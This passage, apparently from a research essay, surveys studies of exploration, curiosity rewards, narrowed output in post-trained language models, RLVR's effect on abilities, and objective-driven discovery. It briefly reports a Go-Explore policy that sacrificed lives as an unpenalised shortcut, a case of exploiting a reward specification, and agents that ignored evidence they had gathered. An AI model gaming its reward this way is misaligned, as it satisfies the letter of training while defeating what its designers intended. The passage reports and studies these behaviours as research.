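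Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms, with an external reward for reaching the last one. An agent with only the external reward never found the room. Adding curiosity usually produced an agent that reached it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. This slowed learning drastically, though some agents eventually learned to reach the last room consistently.

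Rewarding expected information gain would avoid this trap in principle, because an agent that is sure the channels are random learns nothing by pressing the button again. But for a large neural network, information gain is harder to calculate than prediction error.

Curiosity can also help an agent without replacing its task. In the maze without the television, the agent explored better because it received a curiosity reward in addition to the task reward. In a preliminary test on five Atari games that rarely give points, adding a curiosity reward to the game score improved results in four.

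An intrinsic reward can also counteract a misleading external one. *PC-PG* (2020) describes a pair of combination locks in which every correct step carries a small penalty, so a learner that seeks only quick improvement will deliberately fail right away. A learner with a curiosity bonus explored one lock to its end, but it succeeded only about half the time because the other lock might hold the larger reward.

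### Returning before exploring

*Go-Explore* (2019) turned the strategy of the learner that remembers into a general algorithm. The algorithm records the situations it has reached, picks a promising one, returns to it without exploring on the way, and then explores from there. In a simulator that always responds to the same moves in the same way, it can return simply by repeating the moves that worked before. Once it has a solution, it trains a policy by imitation to carry out that solution reliably in less predictable conditions.

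The main tests were two Atari games known for being hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore scored over 43,000 points, almost four times the previous best. When the researchers supplied knowledge about the game, Go-Explore's average score exceeded 650,000. In Pitfall, with similar help, it was the first algorithm to score above zero.

The follow-up paper, *First return, then explore* (2020), reports that Go-Explore can substantially beat the human world record of 1.2 million points in Montezuma's Revenge. It also describes a version that trains a policy to make the return journey. This policy learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or back to a room's entrance sooner, because losing a life carried no penalty. It often reached the treasure room on its last life, and a bug in the game then stopped it from going further. The researchers solved this by ending each attempt at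 the first death.

Burda's agents avoided death because it earned little curiosity reward, while this policy used death as a shortcut. Nobody had asked for either behaviour, but both followed from what training rewarded. An observer therefore can't infer a system's subgoals from a description such as "explores without a task".

### Gathering data for any later reward

In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Jin and colleagues divided learning into two phases. In the first, the learner explores a Markov decision process and records what happens, without receiving any reward. In the second, it receives a reward function, possibly one chosen to make the task as hard as possible, and must find a nearly optimal policy from its records alone.

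To be ready for any reward, the learner must try every action often enough in every significant state, roughly any state that some policy has a reasonable chance of reaching. Acting at random would not achieve this on the combination lock, because it almost never reaches the last steps.

*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) improved the method with a simpler algorithm that needs less data and reduces the learner's uncertainty about every policy under every reward. Jin and colleagues had remarked that the problem is harder when the learner is given the reward only after exploring. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) reports that this extra difficulty disappears in linear Markov decision processes, where a fixed set of features determines both the rewards and the chances of moving between states.

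"Reward-free" reinforcement learning lacks only an external reward. In *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020), the algorithm computes an "exploration-driven reward" from its own uncertainty and plans its actions to maximise it. During this first phase, the learner is therefore still an ordinary reward maximiser, but its reward is for learning.

The records the learner gathers are more neutral than the learner itself, since they are equally useful for different later goals. But neutrality about outcomes is dangerous outside a simulation, because a learner that must try every action in every significant state will also try the harmful ones. A robot in a chemistry laboratory would have to test every mixture, including the explosive ones, unless its designers gave it a reason to avoid them.

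### Goals that a learner sets itself

A learner can also explore by choosing states to reach and practising until it can reach them. *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs* (2020) studies learners that receive no reward and gradually build a collection of policies, one for each state they can reach within a set average number of steps. Each state they learn to reach helps them discover others.

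One test used a lock with six states. Moving right always advances the learner by one state, and moving left sends it back to a random earlier state. To reach the last state, the learner should always move right, and to reach the state just behind its starting point, it should always move left. After training, the learner has a policy for each destination and no preference among them.

*Directed Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* gives a reason why explicit goals may work better than bonuses for visiting uncertain states. The bonuses change whenever the learner discovers something, so it has to relearn which actions lead to the highest total reward. The paper instead proposes training a policy that can reach any given state, so that the learner can go directly to uncertain ones.

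Adding goals improves exploration here, which supports Gwern's point that learning well involves choosing well. The learner has many temporary goals instead of one permanent one, but a user can easily turn it into an agent by naming a destination.

### Language-model agents

Language models start with a lot of knowledge about the world, which can make them explore less. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested models on repeated choices between options with unknown average rewards. When the options had meaningful labels, models explored less and more often chose options that already seemed good. This helped if the labels pointed to the better options and severely hurt performance if they didn't.

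#### Training with and without a task

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of whether a task reward suppresses exploration. They put language models in three text-based worlds, involving household chores, science experiments and crafting, and told them to gather useful information for up to 100 steps. They scored each model by the share of listed checkpoints, such as important objects and places, that it discovered.

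Training on task rewards alone lowered this score from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, both small models. Claude Opus 4.5, which is far more capable and had extensive post-training, scored 89.5%, so training a model to be useful doesn't have to make it a poor explorer.

The researchers then rewarded some models for the checkpoints they discovered. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B completed tasks after each kind of training, with and without a chance to explore first.

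| Training reward | Success without exploring first | Success after exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Tasks and exploration | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Exploration training alone doubled the untrained model's success rate, but rewarding both exploration and task success gave the best results. Ye and colleagues call the exploration phase "goal-free", meaning that the model has no task, but training still rewarded it for finding things the researchers had listed as worth finding.

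An external reward can also encourage exploration if it covers more than one attempt. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trained models to maximise their total reward over several attempts at a task, so that information from an early attempt could help in a later one. These models made more varied attempts than models with standard training, and succeeded more often. The narrowness that Ye and colleagues found may therefore come more from rewarding each attempt separately than from having a task at all.

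#### Settling too early

In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models a limited number of queries to find the best solution to problems with many tempting but mediocre solutions. In one problem, the model looked for the highest point of a hidden curve with many moderate hills and one tall, narrow peak. In another, it explored a tree in which some branches gave good results at first and then hardly improved.

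With 36 queries, GPT-5 reached 85% of the best possible score on the curve and 58% on the tree. Programs a few lines long, which spread out their early queries or usually followed promising branches, reached 94% on both. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that an ideal explorer would gain nothing from splitting the same number of queries between independent runs. Splitting them did improve the models' results, apparently because starting over kept them from sticking with their first idea.

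Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) found signs of the same problem in science with *NewtonBench*, a set of 324 tasks in which a model must discover an altered law of physics, such as gravity with a different exponent, by running simulated experiments. Access to a tool for running code raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 5.8% to 18.9%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50.6% to 40.9% and GPT-5-mini's from 53.1% to 48.1%.

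The weaker model used code mostly for arithmetic, while GPT-5-mini used it mostly to fit formulas to data. Zheng and colleagues suspect stronger models fitted a formula that was good enough and stopped looking for the right one. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could run code even once, its reasoning contained fewer exploratory phrases such as "what if" relative to phrases such as "verify". The researchers describe this evidence as correlational.

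A year later, Mandve and Fernando (2026) tried separating the two activities in *Explore, Then Commit*. A program chose most of the measurements while the model proposed laws, and the model then produced the final answer from the data in a fresh prompt. On medium-difficulty tasks with code, GPT-4.1 needed 8.9 measurements instead of 43.0, and its average prediction error fell from 0.626 to 0.149. It identified the exact law only slightly more often. The program also supplied numerical analyses that the ordinary agent lacked, so the separation may not explain all of the improvement.

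Choosing measurements at random identified laws about as well as choosing those on which the proposed laws disagreed. This is consistent with the combination lock example, because here the program could measure any point immediately, so it had no long path to retrace and no mistake could undo its progress.

#### Ignoring the evidence

Exploration is useful only if the explorer learns from it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 runs of scientific agents in eight domains, including identifying molecules, inferring hidden circuits and operating a microscope. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B.

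In a sample of the written records, agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of cases and never updated a belief in 71%. Only 26% of the records showed an agent revising a belief because a test had refuted it. Agents ignored evidence most often in tasks with a set procedure, where this may do little harm, but they also did so in 60% of the records from tasks that required testing hypotheses.

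The choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds alone cannot fix the problem, but they compared only two general-purpose scaffolds. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) tested a purpose-built one that made an agent record its hypotheses, tests, evidence and changes of belief. An agent that only planned its work spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs, whereas the agent with the new scaffold went through the full cycle from hypothesis to belief update. The result shows that a scaffold can change this behaviour, though an agent can record an update without reasoning well.

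#### Discovery with no assigned question

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer models, also without giving them a task. The models could push, throw and build things in simulated rooms. Fourteen of the rooms each had one altered law of physics, but nobody told the models that anything was unusual. A discovery counted only if the model described the law correctly and its experiments supported the claim.

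GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models made none. In one room, a constant force drove a red ball north, but any push or throw briefly suspended the force. GPT-6 Astra noticed the ball starting to move again, postponed its planned test and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and carried on with its plan.

When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra to look for altered laws and gave it a clue about each room, its discovery rate rose to 28.6% and its average number of turns fell from 39 to 31. The clue may account for much of the improvement. Without a task, the model still stopped exploring after about 40 turns, sometimes with questions unanswered, even when the researchers raised the limit from 100 turns to 500.

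## Creativity in language models before and after reward training

Comparing base models with their post-trained versions gives some idea of how reward training affects creativity. Creativity requires value as well as novelty, so a loss of variety matters only if some of the lost answers were good.

### Random numbers, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions, at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. One was Meta's Llama-Instruct. The other three came from an open recipe called Tulu 3. Of these, one had only supervised fine-tuning, one had direct preference optimisation (DPO), and one had the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning.

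The researchers asked each model 1,500 times for a random integer from 0 to 10. The base models slightly favoured 7. The post-trained models favoured it more strongly, and their answers were roughly ten or more times further from uniform on a standard statistical measure. Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time.

The one exception was that when the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the three 70-billion-parameter Tulu models used the integers more evenly than the base model did. This was because they avoided repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers typically contain about three repeats, but the post-trained models most often produced none.

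Two games tested whether the models could be unpredictable when an opponent could exploit predictable moves. In one, the model played rock paper scissors, and in the other, it hid in one of seven places. The opponent was a program that read the model's probabilities and countered its most likely move. The scores are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hiding, 8B | Hiding, 70B |
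|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, with DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base models did best in both games, but reward training is not the only reason the others did worse. In the hiding game, more than half of the drop in performance from the base model to the full Tulu recipe came from supervised fine-tuning, which only trains the model to predict example answers. In rock paper scissors, most of the drop came after that stage. An opponent that can read a player's mind exploits even small habits, so the gaps would probably be smaller against ordinary opponents.

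For the creative test, three of the 70-billion-parameter models (the base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu model) each wrote five short poems on each of four topics: coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. People compared 720 pairs of poems on originality, pleasantness or personal preference. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic but never the most pleasant one. Preferences correlated with pleasantness (average rank correlation 0.34) but not with originality (−0.08), so training on people's preferences would tend to favour pleasant poems.

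Four topics is a small sample. If the three models were equally original, a particular one would have about a 1 in 81 chance of winning all four contests. A contest for the single best poem also favours a model whose poems vary a lot. The base model's poems were uneven. Their median rank for preference was 10.5 out of 15, yet one of them won a preference contest.

### Do the effects hold in newer models?

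Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact probability that a model gives each number when asked to pick one at random, instead of estimating it from samples. In all 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned version was further from uniform. For numbers from 1 to 30, 13.5% of the base version of Gemma 3 4B's probability would have to move to make the distribution uniform. For the tuned version, the figure was 96.6%, because it answered 17 almost every time.

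The most common answer differed between models, and the base model's most common answer did not predict the tuned model's. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B gave 17 most often, but the tuned version nearly always answered 15. These models have at most 8 billion parameters, and none is from 2026.

*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) tested larger and newer models on 448 problems that ask for a random outcome, such as the number of faulty parts in a batch. A model passed a problem if a statistical test detected no difference between 100 of its answers and the correct distribution. The best model, Nemotron-3 Super, passed 32.6% of the problems, GPT-5.4 passed 15.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 4.7%. An ordinary random number generator passes all of them.

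These companies do not release their base models, so we can't tell from the scores how much post-training contributed. Abaskohi and colleagues write that instruction tuning slightly improved three small open models, but their tables contradict this for two of the models. For example, the base version of Llama-3.2-1B passed 11.3% of the text and code problems, while the tuned version passed 10% of the code problems and 4.2% of the text problems.

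#### Similar answers from different models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as writing a motto or a product description. They turned each answer into a list of numbers (an *embedding*) to measure how similar the answers were. For 79% of the requests, a model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, at 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

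The similarity persists in newer models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors on twelve topics. Responses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805.

However, they doubt that this number means what it seems to. Two answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically score about 0.7 just because they answer the same request in a similar style. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Part of the effect therefore remains under a fairer comparison, but it is smaller than it first appeared.

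The models do repeat some ideas heavily. A river appeared in 80.5% of the newer models' metaphors for time. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has measured how often people today would do so if asked the same question. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

Neither study compares models before and after post-training, so the similarity could come from shared training text. Two papers on story writing partly address this. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) reports that instruction tuning widened the uncertainty gap between models and professionals in 12 to 20 of 22 comparisons, depending on the measure. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) examined two model families at successive stages of post-training.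 For all ten story prompts, the stories became more predictable after supervised fine-tuning and still more so after DPO.

### How a reward narrows the output

The formula behind the earlier example of flattery also shows how a reward can reduce variety. If π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of an answer y, r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, training should multiply each probability by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescale so that the total is 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this by setting the derivative of the penalised reward to zero for each answer's new probability π(y), while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1. The result is

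log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + constant.

Suppose a model has four possible endings for a story, the reward is 1 for the first and 0 for the others, and β is 0.25. The first ending's probability is multiplied by e⁴, or about 54.6.

| Ending | Before training | Reward | After multiplying | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hero returns home | 0.4 | 1 | 21.84 | 0.973 |
| The hero dies | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.013 |
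| The hero joins the enemy | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.009 |
| The narrator was lying | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.004 |

The entropy falls from 1.28 to 0.15 nats. With a stronger penalty (β = 1), the probability of the first ending would rise only to 0.64, and the entropy would fall only to 1.01 nats.

Entropy can fall without reducing variety among the good answers. Suppose the first two endings are both good and earn a reward of 1. With β = 0.25, their probabilities become 0.57 and 0.43, which keeps their ratio at four to three. The entropy falls to 0.73 only because the bad endings have almost disappeared. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) makes the same distinction for correct and incorrect answers. By the formula alone, training narrows the choice among good answers only if it rewards some of them more than others.

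Human raters may well do this without meaning to. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), people tend to favour answers that a base model already finds likely, even when the alternatives are just as correct. Suppose this taste adds a · log π₀(y) to the reward. The formula then gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + a/β).

With a = 0.5 and β = 0.25, training cubes each probability and then rescales them, so the four endings go from 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%. The raters' preference for the first ending over the second added only 0.14 points to its reward, but training more than doubled the odds of the first ending and made the last one rare.

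The random numbers are harder to explain this way. Few raters can have a strong preference for 17, and if every number earned the same reward, the formula would leave the probabilities unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning may be partly responsible, since it trains models on a narrow set of examples. Models may also learn to give one confident answer on tasks where only one answer is right, and then do the same on other tasks.

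In practice, training can also miss the solution that the formula describes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that can't represent the ideal mixture of all valid answers. If β is small, any gain in the share of valid answers outweighs closeness to the base model, so training may produce a model that gives only a few of the valid answers.

### Narrow output is not the same as a goal

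A model that always answers 17 is very predictable, but nothing suggests that it has the goal of increasing the number of 17s in the world. It is like the mouse that always turns left, which scores zero on MEG for the goal of getting cheese.

A system can also be unpredictable because it has a goal. The safest way to play rock paper scissors against the opponent that West and Potts used is to choose each move with probability one third. A player that worked this out and did it perfectly would be pursuing victory as well as anyone could, yet MEG would give it zero because its moves can't be predicted better than chance. An observer would have to change the game to detect the goal. If paper started to earn double points, a player that wanted points would change how often it chose each move, while one that chose randomly out of habit would not.

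Rewarding a system for variety does not keep it free of goals either. Suppose developers reward a writing agent whenever its story differs from everything in an online library. The agent might learn to search the library first and avoid what it finds. It would then change its stories whenever the library changed, as a system with the goal of adding something new would.

The loss of variety after post-training is therefore poor evidence that a model has acquired goals, and restoring the variety would not remove any goals it has.

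### Restoring variety

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased the variety of the embeddings. The most effective ones reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not test whether the metaphors were good.

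*Verbalized sampling* means prompting the model for several answers and their probabilities, then having a program pick one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee. A model that writes the same joke every time may still be able to list four others. In the story example, the model might list all four endings with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program would use the least likely ending in about one story out of ten.

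This relies on models being better at describing a distribution than at sampling from it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) supports that assumption by showing that more than 94% of calls returned the same option when all options should have been equally likely. Abaskohi and colleagues similarly found that Qwen3.5-35B mentioned a wide range of numbers in its written reasoning but kept giving the same final answer.

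The program that makes the choice needs a real source of randomness. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* warns that if the model writes the code itself, it may fix the random seed, as is common practice, and every run will then make the same choice.

#### Changing the training

Developers can also try to prevent the loss by strengthening the penalty β, but this can make the model solve far fewer problems. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares a strong penalty with *replay*, in which the model keeps practising different correct solutions that it found earlier in training. In a planning task, the strong penalty preserved more variety than replay, and the model solved slightly more problems within eight attempts (82.5% against 79.7%). In a mathematical task, the strong penalty again preserved more variety, but the model solved only 20.7% of problems, compared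 with 81.6% for replay.

Another approach is to reward variety directly. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several such methods, including one that selects good but rare answers for training and one that rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

A more radical change is to train the model to produce each answer *in proportion to* its reward, as generative flow networks do:

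π(y) = R(y) / Σ R(y′).

If four endings earn rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, this model uses them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, whereas a model that maximises reward always uses the first. The two kinds of training are closely related, because the earlier formula gives exactly this distribution when the starting model gives every answer the same probability, β = 1 and the reward is the logarithm of R.

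Sampling in proportion to reward works badly when mediocre answers far outnumber good ones. Suppose ten excellent stories earn a reward of 1 each and a million dull ones earn 0.01 each. The dull stories' rewards add up to 10,000 and the excellent stories' to 10, so the model would write a dull story 99.9% of the time. Raising every reward to a higher power helps, but it also moves the model back towards maximising reward.

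All of these remedies leave open who decides which new answers are good. Language models may be poor judges. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, every post-trained model failed a basic check when asked which story was more creative, although both base models passed. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models and language-model judges matched human ratings less well for answers on which people's tastes differed. The Scientist AI's split between a generator and an estimator, which it uses for factual claims, is therefore harder to apply to art.

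### Does reward training create abilities or sharpen them?

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) is post-training that rewards answers for passing an automatic check. It clearly makes models more reliable, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches models to solve new problems or just makes them quicker to find solutions they could already produce.

The usual test is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and B in none, so its pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%. But within 256 attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would solve only A. Its pass@256 therefore falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

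In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested several model families on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The reward-trained models did better than their base models when given few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematical benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

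A model can guess a correct number after faulty reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest solvable problems in one set. The base model found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems it answered. The researchers conclude that current RLVR sharpens abilities the base model already has.

The reweighting formula explains the gain in reliability but not the loss of solvable problems. If every correct answer gets a reward of 1 and every wrong one gets 0, reweighting always raises the chance of success. With β = 0.25, problem B would rise from 2% to 53%. A fall in pass@256 must therefore come from something the formula leaves out, such as habits learned on one problem spreading to another where they don't help.

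With common RLVR methods, a model also learns nothing from the reward when all its attempts at a problem fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that these methods compare each attempt with the average of its group, so when all of them fail, none is better than average. This often happens on problems that would require a new ability.

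#### Evidence for new abilities

Reward training does not always lower the share of problems a model solves within many attempts (pass@k). In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that training raised the share OLMo-2-1B solved within 256 attempts from 94.5% to 96.9%, and the share it solved at the first attempt from 58.0% to 61.3%. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training the much larger Qwen3-14B raised the share it solved at the first attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered the share it solved within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%.

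Despite the second increase, Bangera and Gupta favour the sharpening explanation, because the base model could already solve nearly all the problems and its internal ability to recognise faulty reasoning hardly changed during training.

An average can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that training enabled the model to solve some that the base model had failed 256 times. As training went on, the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others.

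Defenders of RLVR reply that most experiments stop too early. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that training has two stages. At first it mainly strengthens solutions that already work, which can narrow the range of solvable problems. With longer training, the model starts to explore less likely solutions, and the range can grow. If this is right, both sides' measurements may be correct but taken at different stages of training.

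Cai and colleagues got a larger gain by adding a little teaching. In each of three rounds, they found the problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave it a stronger model's solutions to 20 of them, and then continued with RLVR. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The result shows that adding a stronger model's solutions to RLVR can move the limit, but it doesn't show that rewards alone can.

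Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes models that already had the separate skills for a task and learned to combine them through reinforcement learning. The base model might have had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing that combination. No one could have found the solution by sampling the base model, and most people would call it a new ability, although strictly speaking training only made it more probable. Much human creativity also consists of combining familiar things.

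The extreme version of the sharpening view, that rewards can never extend what a model can do in practice, therefore looks wrong, but the milder version is well supported for short training runs on small and medium-sized models. We can learn little about originality from either version, because a problem counts as solved under pass@k whether the solution is ordinary or surprising.

### Discoveries made with an objective

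The best evidence that objectives can help creativity comes from systems that search for a result someone has specified. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes programs, and scores from automated evaluators direct the search.

*Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to problems where each test is expensive. A language model proposes designs, and a statistical model trained on earlier results predicts how well each one will perform and how uncertain that prediction is. The system then chooses what to test by balancing expected performance against what it could learn from each test.

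They compared their system with a language model that only reflected on its earlier results. Their system reduced prediction error 2.4 times as much when improving a program for training neural networks. In antibody design, its average binding energy was 18.2% lower after 200 tests (lower is better). On a molecular design task with several aims, it scored 62.4% higher than the language model alone and 63.1% higher than a standard optimisation method that used no language model.

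All of these systems had an objective, including the ones that did worse, so the experiments don't compare having an objective with not having one. They do show that good proposals and accurate feedback work well together.

#### The Unique Games Conjecture

A stronger example came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science, along with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

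This is strong evidence against the view that a fixed, ambitious target rules out originality, because the target was extremely precise and the route to it still surprised an expert. It also shows that the narrow habits of post-trained models, such as always choosing 17, need not prevent a model from finding something new when a problem requires it.

This case conflicts less with Lehman and Stanley's argument about stepping stones. Mathematicians had spent years proving related results without knowing which would turn out to be useful, and an AI system can draw on that work. Checking a proof also requires no taste, unlike judging a poem. People had done the hard part of creative judgement long before, when they decided which question was worth answering.

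The success also can't show how much the goal contributed, because a goal can enter such a project in several places. Developers may have trained the model with rewards, somebody asked it to prove a particular statement, and somebody selected the successful proof from the model's output. The model presumably also had far more knowledge and computation than any system in the experiments without objectives. Nobody has reported giving a comparable model the same resources but no goal to see what it found.

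### An experiment that would isolate the goal

A fair test would train three versions of the same base model, each with the same amount of computation. The first would continue learning to predict mathematical text, the second would be rewarded for proving assigned statements, and the third would be rewarded for proving any correct statement that differed from those already known. Researchers would then give each version two kinds of prompt, one naming an open problem and the other asking it to explore the same area of mathematics freely.

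|  | Prompt names a problem | Prompt invites free exploration |
|---|---|---|
| More text prediction | Goal in the prompt only | No assigned goal |
| Reward for assigned proofs | Goal in training and prompt | Goal in training only |
| Reward for new proofs | Reward for novelty, goal in the prompt | Reward for novelty only |

Each of the six combinations would get the same number of attempts and the same proof checker. Mathematicians who didn't know where a result came from would judge how original and interesting it was. The researchers would have to count every output, including failures, and use problems that were still unsolved when the training data ended.

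The researchers would also need to adjust the sampling temperature so that the versions produced equally varied attempts. Otherwise, a difference might come from narrow output rather than from the goal. They would then need to test whether each version had acquired goals of its own, for example by changing what a proof would achieve and seeing whether the model behaved differently. A reward during training doesn't guarantee such a goal, as the work on models' stated preferences showed.

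If the version trained on assigned proofs solved more of the named problems, that would confirm that objectives help to reach known targets. If Lehman and Stanley are right, the models exploring freely would find more results that nobody had thought to ask for. If the prompt mattered much more than the training, developers might get most of the benefit of a goal by stating it for each task, without training the model to pursue it.
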